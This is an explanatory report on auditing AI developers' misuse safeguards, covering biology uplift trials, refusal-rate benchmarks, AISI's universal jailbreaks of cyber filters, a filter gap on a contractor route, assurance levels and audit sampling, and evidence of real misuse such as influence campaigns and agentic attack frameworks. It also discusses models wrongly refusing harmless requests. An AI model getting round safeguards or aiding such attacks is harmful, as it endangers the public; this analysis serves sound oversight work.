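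Both groups took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI but got no other instruction. They received goals, a stocked laboratory and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a kind that scientists commonly use to carry genes. Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

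Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect, so the result doesn't show that AI made no difference. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the result to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

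The partial results, by contrast, favor the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that a very large benefit is unlikely.

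The participants' records give some idea of why the benefit was small. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though asking about a photograph of sick-looking cells is an obvious step. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial also shows the risk of relying on expert opinion to choose bottleneck steps. The researchers had expected cell growing to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing virus were much harder than expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

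The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants didn't have to find equipment or materials, or combine the tasks into one project. But it was harder in others, because they had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design.

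The trial's greatest limitation now is its age. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol came out about a year after the trial started. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. A developer who cites the trial to show that a model from late 2026 is safe is relying on results from very different models.

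Trials on a computer are quicker than hands-on trials and give different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a science background took written biology tests over two months, and 47 with science degrees or similar backgrounds did programming tasks. People with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. So novices can get a lot of correct biology from a model, but the Active Site trial suggests that, at least in mid-2025, much of the benefit disappeared in hands-on work. An evaluator who has only a newer model's scores from written tests can't tell how much of the benefit would disappear in hands-on work now.

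### Whether the safeguards hold

Safeguard tests first check whether the product refuses what it should and answers everything else. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand. SecureBio thinks models should refuse 249 of them for everyone and another 149 for everyone except vetted researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many come close to a dangerous subject, and models should always answer them.

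GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. SecureBio says the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts.

OpenAI's own figures look much better. In its tests, the model without filters responded acceptably to 94% of severe biological prompts, and the filter system caught about 95% of a separate set. But a prompt that gets past the model may well get past the filter too, so even if both figures are right, multiplying the two failure rates, which gives about 3 in 1,000, is not a valid way to estimate how many dangerous prompts get through.

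The two organisations also measured different things. OpenAI counts a safe partial answer as a success, while BioTIER checks whether the model refused and doesn't yet grade how useful an answer would be to an attacker. Some of the answers in the 34% that got through may have been vague or wrong. OpenAI and SecureBio may also disagree about which questions are dangerous. An auditor with both sets of figures should ask for the prompts that SecureBio thought should be refused but OpenAI's product answered, and have outside biologists read the answers.

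Results like this can also go out of date within months. While SecureBio was finishing its three-month study of BioTIER, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the prompts that models should refuse, and GPT-5.5 Pro began refusing fewer. Developers can change their filters without releasing a new model, so the 66% may not describe the product the public got in July, let alone the one on sale today.

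### A refusal rate applied to a million requests

Suppose a product with these two rates receives a million requests, of which 100 are high-risk. The number 100 is made up, since outsiders don't know the true figure.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk requests | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| Safe requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,065 | 989,935 | 1,000,000 |

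The product answers 34 high-risk requests and refuses about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one refusal in 150 involves a high-risk request, even though the product answers 99% of harmless requests. If the company also suspended every account that triggered a refusal, nearly all the people it suspended would be innocent. If staff reviewed every refusal, they would read about 150 cases to find each high-risk one, and they would never see the 34 high-risk requests that the product answered.

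The figure of 10,000 is very uncertain because one per cent of BioTIER's 144 safe prompts is only one or two prompts. If the model refused one, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate would run from about 0.02% to 3.8%, or roughly 200 to 38,000 wrongly refused requests.

Even that interval assumes that the test prompts resemble real requests, and they don't. SecureBio deliberately made many of the safe prompts borderline, whereas most real requests have nothing to do with biology, so 1% is probably too high for ordinary traffic. The dangerous prompts are unrepresentative too, because specialists wrote them in English as single questions. A real attacker may lack the vocabulary, hide the purpose or spread a project over weeks. These differences could make real attackers easier or harder to stop than the test suggests.

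OpenAI partly addresses this problem by taking past ChatGPT conversations, having the new model rewrite the last reply, and counting how often the new reply breaks OpenAI's rules. This gives a forecast based on something close to real traffic. For example, OpenAI predicted about 9 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. But the forecasts are less accurate for rare events, and people planning a biological attack are surely very rare. OpenAI also uses only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, which a careful criminal would probably not do.

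### When attackers try again

Attackers can try again after a refusal. If a model had a 66% chance of refusing each attempt and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts got through would be 1 − 0.66³, or about 71%. With a 90% chance of refusal, it would be about 27%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. The 66% refusal rate is an average over many prompts. The product might always refuse two-thirds of them and never refuse the rest, in which case the chance of an answer would stay at 34% however often an attacker asked again. But an attacker who learns from each refusal does better on the third attempt than on the first. A company that notices repeated attempts through account checks may also ban the user before he succeeds.

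OpenAI's threat model is somewhat reassuring here because it assumes that an attacker needs many answers. Suppose he needs ten and has a 71% chance of getting each one within three tries. If the attempts were independent, his chance of getting all ten would be 0.71 to the power of 10, or about 3%. This is a reasonable argument for having several imperfect safeguards, but it fails if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, because that one success gives him all ten answers. OpenAI therefore told its outside red teams to concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks.

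Four private organisations attacked GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks. The best of these at first completed 10% of the tasks in a set of cyber exercises despite the safeguards, and 0% after OpenAI made changes. The drop to 0% shows that the changes work against an attack OpenAI already knew about, but it is little evidence of whether they would stop attacks OpenAI hasn't seen.

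AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, with OpenAI making repairs in between, and found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round. It often needed only hours to develop one, and the jailbroken model seemed to lose none of its hacking ability. Unlike criminals, the testers could read the exact wording of the rules and the reasoning of the model that enforces them, and could see immediately how the filters had classified each message. A criminal would probably need longer, but could spend months on it and might be able to use a method somebody else had found. By launch, OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

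## Auditing the developer's organisation and decisions

Even a filter that withstands all red-teaming gives no protection on routes where someone has switched it off. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biology filters had been off for about 133 million exchanges between Claude and contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers were not alerted to the requests the filters would have caught. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a would-be attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

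Outside testers with ordinary accounts would have correctly reported that the filters they encountered worked. To find the gap, someone had to ask which routes to the model existed, who could change the settings on each, and whether anybody checked. Most protection against misuse depends on the organisation. Banning a user achieves little if they can open a new account the next morning, and an alert at 3 a.m. is only useful if somebody reads it. Anyone who steals the model weights can run the model without the developer's filters. A worrying test result may not prevent a release if an executive can overrule the safety team.

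Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one of its parts. They describe four ways to make this mistake:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier version, perhaps one built for a single customer, goes unexamined.
- Staff change the system after the test, for instance by relaxing a filter's threshold.
- Parts that are safe alone become unsafe together, as when an attacker splits a forbidden request between two chats.
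- The public product is secure but the computers that store the weights are not. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

### The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he says he learned at OpenAI that nobody forces companies to work with outside experts, so they "kind of write their own rules". He and about 40 co-authors propose that outside organisations verify developers' safety and security claims, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best, and mainly models whose weights the public can't download.

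The audits would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues found that company policies and the recent California and New York laws cover misuse only partly, while the EU's Code of Practice covers it fully. An auditor who checks a company only against its own policy may therefore never look at fraud or sexual images.

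The lead auditor has to combine evidence about models and their surrounding software, about computing hardware, and about governance. Hardware is relevant to misuse because records of computing use can reveal a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor. Governance includes who makes release decisions, who responds to incidents, and what incentives people had when they wrote the documents the auditor reads.

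Brundage and colleagues also want auditing to continue after the first report. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, review major events such as a release or a serious incident as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that can change overnight, such as filter settings.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor sees and how much she has to take on trust.

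At AAL-1, "limited assurance", an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. She can query several versions of the model, turn the safety classifiers on and off, read a small number of internal documents and interview key staff. She largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. She might report that in three weeks she found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. She can say very little about the company's other products.

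An AAL-2 ("moderate assurance") audit takes months and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor gets partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments. She reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers get. She still assumes that the areas she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. She can then conclude, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

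At AAL-3 ("high assurance"), the lead auditor stays for years, with full access to the models and the authority to examine any system or decision. The auditor observes major decisions as the company makes them and checks computing records for undisclosed training runs. The auditor could then report that no hidden run exceeded an agreed size, but would have to assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors involved is honest and competent.

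AAL-4, "very high assurance", is for readers who think the company would cheat if it could. Several independently chosen teams continuously verify its conduct, using tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, rewards for whistleblowers and destructive tests on samples of hardware. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed.

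They estimated the costs "with very high uncertainty", and their dates for the upper levels assume large investments soon after January 2026.

| Level | Rough cost | Feasible when, as estimated in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
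| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

### The audit step by step

Few organisations have all the skills for this work. Homewood and colleagues rated the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) high on compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and evaluators such as METR the reverse. They propose combining the two, although staff may then be unsure who is responsible for what. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit.

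The steps below draw on both papers.

1. **Scope.** A contract lists the claims, products and period under audit. The auditor keeps the right to widen the scope if she finds something unexpected, and records every exclusion, such as contractors' accounts.
2. **Criteria.** She turns each claim into something she can check. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking a promise into "controls", specific measures that are either in place or not. If a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after release, the controls might include two named people who monitor it and a quarterly review of the threat model.
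3. **Evidence plan.** Before she sees any results, she writes down which evidence would count as a pass and which as a failure, so that she can't move the bar later.
4. **Document review.** She reads organisation charts, board minutes, written procedures, approval emails and incident reports. These are fairly cheap to provide, but many of them only show what managers intended.
5. **Interviews.** She asks the people who do the work what happens in practice, and follows a real alert from start to finish. Staff may hold back because they fear retaliation or doubt that anything will change, so she needs private interviews and an anonymous channel.
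6. **Log sampling.** She draws cases at random from the complete records and checks whether staff did what the procedure requires.
7. **Independent re-testing.** She repeats some of the company's tests and sends test requests of her own.
8. **Draft findings.** She sets out the evidence and reasoning for each finding in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps.
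9. **Factual correction.** The company can correct errors and supply missing evidence. She records its objections and her answers, and an arbitrator handles disputes that they can't settle. The company doesn't get to negotiate the verdict.
10. **Conclusion.** She gives a result for each criterion and states the assurance level. If the company refused access without a good reason, she counts that against it.
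11. **Expiry conditions.** She lists the changes that would invalidate her conclusion, such as a new model version, a different filter threshold or a new way for customers to reach the model.

### Sampling 300 flagged requests

Suppose a developer claims that staff review every flagged biology request within 24 hours. An auditor draws 300 flagged requests at random from the past year and finds that staff reviewed all of them in time.

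The calculation that required 59 clean alerts for a 95% threshold also applies here. Since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that staff were late on no more than about 1% of flagged requests. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same bound. She can't confirm that staff reviewed every flagged request on time. If the filter flagged 50,000 requests that year, her result is compatible with up to about 500 late reviews. If she had found one late review, the claim would be false as written and the upper bound would be about 1.6%.

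Late reviews can also cluster. If nobody was on duty for one day of the year, a random sample of 300 requests has a 44% chance of including none from that day, assuming requests arrive evenly. An attacker who knew the rota would choose that day, so it makes sense to draw extra cases from nights and holidays.

The calculation is invalid if the developer chooses the sample. If staff were late on 10% of requests, a random sample of 300 would contain about 30 late ones, but a manager who wanted a clean result could pick all 300 from the other 90%. An employee could also bias the sample by accident by exporting a list of completed reviews, which would leave out the worst failures, the requests that nobody reviewed. The auditor should take the list of flags directly from the filter's log, check it for gaps and pick the cases with her own random numbers. She should also compare the review times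 with another record, such as when reviewers logged in, in case someone entered the times afterwards.

Requests that should have been flagged but weren't are harder to audit. If people send 1,000 dangerous requests and the filter flags 700, staff can review all 700 within an hour and never see the other 300. At Anthropic, a sample of flagged requests could have shown that every one was handled correctly, even though 133 million contractor exchanges had no recorded flags.

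An auditor learns little about what the filter misses by sampling unflagged requests at random. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including any. The auditor will learn more by sending 300 dangerous requests that biologists have written for the test. If the filter flags them all, it probably misses no more than about 1% of similar requests, though a real attacker may write quite differently.

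An auditor can also have a second model search the unflagged traffic, as Anthropic did after it learned of the contractor gap. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

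That is reassuring about the 62. But there were about 378 red-teaming transcripts, and finding no bad ones in a sample of 30 is compatible, at the same 95% level, with as many as 34 bad ones among the 378. Anthropic had also acknowledged that a red-teaming job would have been enough for an infiltrator, so an infiltrator could most easily have hidden in these transcripts. An outside auditor would have had good reason to ask for all 378.

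### What reviewers have done so far

No completed audit of a developer's misuse controls at AAL-2 or above appears to be public. The closest equivalents are plans, reviews of other risks and a trial on simpler systems.

In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on compliance reviews, so they outlined three versions. In the cheapest, an accounting firm reads high-level material such as public statements, organisation charts and board minutes, and grades the company's promises as written. This version would almost certainly have missed the contractor gap. In the most thorough, accountants and specialists also examine logs and live systems, and repeat the review every 12 months.

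Two developers, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had already committed to such reviews. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to commission one about once a year. The reviewer will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but won't assess "substantive outcomes". Anthropic doesn't appear to have published such a review yet.

In a review of itself on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the policy's first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. That reason is sensible, but a company that reviews itself can respond to a missed deadline by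 extending it. An outsider might also have worried more about the weak tests, since they make a model look safer than it is.

An auditor can use the same policy to find out who may overrule a safety finding. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to release the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the Trust must approve the assessment only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. An auditor could compare the dates on the approvals with the release date, and look for objections that the decision-makers set aside.

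Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. A grave biological risk alone wouldn't trigger this requirement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

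Most completed outside reviews are about models that misbehave, but misuse auditors can learn from how they went. METR (2025) examined unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. This led to several revisions of both the report and METR's review. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

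Reviewers have also disagreed with a developer in public. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR was judging the argument, so the risk may still have been low. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more editorial independence and more direct access to non-public information than in earlier outside evaluations. The report covered risks from the companies' internal use of AI, but a misuse auditor can cite that access as a precedent if one of these companies refuses something similar.

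The trial on simpler systems comes from Carnegie Mellon University, in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026). They prefer "assurance" to "audit" because they want reviewers to examine processes as well as results throughout a system's life, and to help improve the system. Their framework consists of a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each group of people involved, a scale for rating the system against best practice, and a report template.

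The team applied the framework to a document-labelling tool at a large private firm and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing, and then interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the framework is comprehensive, usable in both settings and good at finding problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

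This is modest evidence, because the researchers tested their own framework, and did so on tools of little use to an attacker. The table of responsibilities would still be useful in a misuse audit, where auditors examining the contractor gap would ask early on whose job it was to check the setting. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that all audits of organisations assume good processes lead to good outcomes. They consider this assumption widely accepted but say that proving it would take long studies in many fields.

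Ratings can reveal that a company has weakened its own policy, which a compliance audit would miss. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers an index in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, graded no company above a C+. The institute's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments.

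The six companies behind the September pledge have agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place, so some auditors may start work before they have those standards to check.

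### Objections to organisational audits

The cost is easiest to defend for the largest developers, since even several million dollars a year is less than Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund would have collected from each of them. The burden on small companies is one reason to reserve the higher levels for the most dangerous models. Skilled people may be harder to find than money, but some valuable checks take little time. For example, an auditor with the right records could probably check 300 flagged requests in a few days.

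Audits also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published one version of its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and had another by 3 March, and METR (2026) reviewed each separately. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Findings about a particular filter may be wrong after the next update, while findings about who approves releases or how many reviewers work at night go out of date less quickly because these arrangements change more slowly.

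Automated monitoring can help auditors check the filters. Software that sent a test request through the contractors' route every day could have exposed the gap within a day, if the auditor had known the route existed. But nobody has settled how big a change should invalidate a finding. Counting every small update would quickly invalidate any audit of a company that updates its systems often, while counting only major releases would let the company loosen a filter between them and keep its clean report.

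The most serious objection to the audits possible today is that developers could deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. Employees also have a motive to stay silent together, because a successful release can make everyone's shares more valuable. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. Unannounced test requests and private interviews make lying harder but not impossible, because the company still controls the systems that produce the logs. Anyone who suspects a developer of bad faith should therefore give little weight to a clean report at AAL-1 or AAL-2.

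The levels can seem more precise than they are. Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions preliminary sketches, and they recommend measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until someone does, one firm may rate an audit AAL-2 when another would rate it AAL-1. Each level also combines access, time, breadth and trust, which can vary separately. An auditor might have complete access to the biology filter's logs and no access to information about the security of the weights, and a single level for the whole audit would hide the difference.

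Customers may also mistake the assurance level (AAL) for a safety grade. The level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" should also have to publish the auditor's conclusion and a list of what the auditor accepted without verifying.

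## Using evidence of real misuse

Laboratory tests can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. For instance, AISI's hardest simulated company had nobody defending its network. NIST points out that causing harm outside the laboratory often takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Criminals may have older tools that suit them better, and controls on physical materials may do more than any filter to prevent someone from building a weapon.

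Errors that understate risk are easier to overlook than those that overstate it, because criminals may find uses that no evaluator thought to test. In November 2026, British officials described a wave of AI-assisted attacks that exploited weaknesses as simple as default passwords. A model that failed on AISI's hardest network might still carry out such attacks successfully and cheaply against thousands of companies.

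An auditor needs to know how criminals use AI models. This is hard to find out because victims rarely know what software an attacker used, and the AI developer, which might know, controls access to its logs.

### The Princeton comment

In September 2024, four researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy commented on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 (CITP, 2024). They agreed with NIST that outsiders should test models, but wanted developers to also help detect misuse at the "attack surface", where an attacker uses what the model has produced. The attack surface for disinformation is typically a social network, and for software flaws it may be the code that critical infrastructure runs on.

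CITP asked developers to identify the main attack surface for each threat and help the people who defend it. For example, a developer could give the makers of critical software early access to a new model so that they can find flaws in their software before criminals do. It could also give social networks a tool that recognises its watermarked text, even if the tool isn't available to the public.

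The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend entirely on which model the attacker chose, since a fake account has to post somewhere, whichever model wrote its posts. CITP conceded that sophisticated groups could avoid the watermark by using an open model, but thought the tool would still catch groups with fewer resources.

The comment also warned that better supporting software, or more computing time, can improve an AI agent's ability to attack as much as a new generation of model would. The risk can therefore rise even when no developer has released anything, and a company that tests only at release will miss the increase.

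The platforms and organizations that an operation targets or uses often see only part of it. In 2025, OpenAI found a Chinese campaign that posted short comments on X and placed Spanish-language articles on Latin American news sites. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, said in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) that his team could connect the comments to the articles only because it could see how the operators used AI. X could have seen the comments and the news sites could have seen the articles, but neither had any obvious reason to link them.

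### What each source shows and misses

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' threat reports | What users asked for; links between accounts | Use of other companies' models; users who hid their purpose; whatever the company doesn't publish |
| Security agencies | Attacks that victims report; intelligence that others can't see | Victims who never noticed or never called; often, which model the attacker used |
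| Regulators' breach reports | Breaches that companies discover and must report | Whether AI helped; crimes that involve no data breach |
| Police records | Fraud and abuse that victims report; chats on seized computers | Victims who are too embarrassed to come forward; tools that officers didn't ask about |
| Hospital records | Unusual poisonings and infections | Plots that failed; any link to a model |
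| Incident databases | Cases from many companies and countries in one place | Cases that nobody made public |
| Outside researchers and security firms | Attackers' servers, tools and mistakes; misuse that the developer overlooked | Most conversations with the model; victims they have no contact with |

These sources also copy from one another. For instance, one entry in the AI Incident Database combines an OpenAI announcement with press stories about it. An auditor who counted both the entry and OpenAI's report would count the same discovery twice.

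A few companies can see both how attackers use their AI models and the breaches attackers cause. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) covers a threat report that combines evidence of misuse of Google's Gemini models with breach investigations by Mandiant, Google's security business. The report also describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal other people's AI accounts. These accounts are registered to legitimate customers, so checks on who opened them don't help much.

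Cases of misuse that outsiders discover are especially useful to an auditor because each one is a small test of the developer's own detection. Fortune (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on data from the firm Gambit Security, that Russian-speaking criminals used SpaceX's coding assistant Cursor to hack a Belgian chemical company and six other firms. Anyone auditing Cursor should ask whether SpaceX had already caught these users.

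### OpenAI's two influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian campaign ran a fake research institute, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The institute's staff in Latin America interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who employed them. In Peru, the operators said they had posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding activities that featured the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news story about the event, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI gave the campaign the second-highest rating on an impact scale, above every other operation it had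 disrupted.

That rating measures the campaign's impact, and AI's share of it may have been small. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), an NPR report, says the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and that a minority of the work involved making fakes with AI. The Iranians relied on it more, to polish and pitch nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. But Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* says OpenAI found both groups' methods largely similar to those used before generative AI. The Russians could probably have done most of what they did without ChatGPT.

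Much of the evidence for the Russian campaign's success comes from reports by its operators, who had a motive to impress their bosses and asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for. OpenAI couldn't corroborate all of their claims. It also didn't say how many accounts it had banned, so outsiders can't judge how large the operation was on its platform.

The group wrote its reports with OpenAI's tools, which helped OpenAI catch it. A more careful group would have written them elsewhere, so the cases that developers publish probably overrepresent careless attackers relative to competent ones.

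### Britain's and Japan's figures

The wave of attacks in Britain came to light through victims. On 24 November, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued advice on "autonomous offensive frameworks" such as ARTEX and Cairn, which are free programs that direct a team of AI agents to look for weaknesses in a network. They began as tools for testing a company's own defences, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers quickly adopted them, often together with open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that the NCSC had recorded several incidents since September. The attackers took minutes to find simple weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, and they didn't use new vulnerabilities.

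"Several incidents" is a small number for judging a national trend, and the NCSC's other figures suggest that it hears about only some attacks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* says the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, while its early warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises. Some of those suspicions were no doubt false alarms, but many victims probably never reported an attack.

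Counting the attackers' machines could instead overstate misuse. The security firm Infrawatch found these frameworks on 8,105 computers, but some of those may belong to people testing their own systems.

Japan's numbers are much larger, but their cause is less clear. Companies there must report a breach of personal information within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble*, an article on the website Nippon.com, reports that the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October. That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring.

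The article says that many of these breaches "are thought to" involve AI. In The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, Harumichi Yuasa of Meiji University said that recent incidents appeared to involve advanced AI that scans for vulnerabilities and exploits them. Mihoko Matsubara, a cybersecurity strategist at the telecoms company NTT, was more cautious in ABC Color's *Una ola de ciberataques en Japón filtra millones de datos* (2026), saying that nobody had confirmed the use of AI in the latest attacks, although it wouldn't be surprising.

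One attack can also produce many reports, because a breach at a cloud provider can expose data from many companies, each of which may have to file one. Publicity may also have led companies to look for breaches they had missed, and the date of a report is a poor guide to when the thief got in. MM Research Institute counted only 193 incidents in all of October, according to Financial Times figures relayed by the Turkish news site TRT Haber, but that was 138% more than in September. Both counts therefore support a real increase in reported breaches, though an auditor can't use either to determine how much of the increase is due to AI.

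Investigators need more specific evidence than speed to attribute an attack to AI, because ordinary scripts are fast too. They might match a developer's logs to the time and target of the attack, or find an agent's files on the attacker's server. South Korean investigators may have such a lead, since a CrowdStrike report suggests that a Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX against financial companies there. An auditor should record what kind of evidence supports each case, and list confirmed, probable and unknown cases separately.

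### Marginal risk in six steps

Even a confirmed case doesn't show that the model made things worse, because the attacker might have managed just as well without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) devised a framework for assessing marginal risk, which is how much open models add to the risk from closed models and older technology such as web search. They surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies didn't clearly assess marginal risk in most cases. Two of the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also signed the Princeton comment, which recommends the same approach for closed models.

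Their framework has six steps, which the attacks in Britain illustrate well because many of the attackers used open models.

1. Specify the threat. Criminals point a free framework at systems that are exposed to the internet. An open model, or resold access to a closed one, plans the attack. The criminals want to steal data or disrupt services.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models. Criminals scanned for exposed systems and guessed passwords long before they had AI, and they can now do it with closed models too.
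3. Consider the existing defences. Companies can take systems off the public internet, require strong authentication and limit how often anyone can try to log in. Many haven't done so.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The NCSC reports faster and cheaper attacks, and the rise coincided with the release of the free frameworks this year. But nobody has published a comparison with similar criminals who used ordinary scripts or closed models.
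5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. The NCSC's advice consists largely of familiar measures, along with some aimed at agents, such as planting false credentials that waste an agent's time and budget. The measures are well understood, but thousands of organisations would have to adopt them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The number of incidents is small, and the public evidence doesn't show what share of attackers used open models. The analysis also assumes that the rise isn't just a result of victims paying more attention.

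On this evidence, AI agents probably add some risk over older tools, mainly by making attacks faster and cheaper. It is much less clear that open models add risk over closed ones, because an attacker who lost access to an open model might buy access to a closed one from a reseller. That conclusion would change if investigators found that most of the attackers used open models and couldn't have afforded anything else.

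### Objections to the framework

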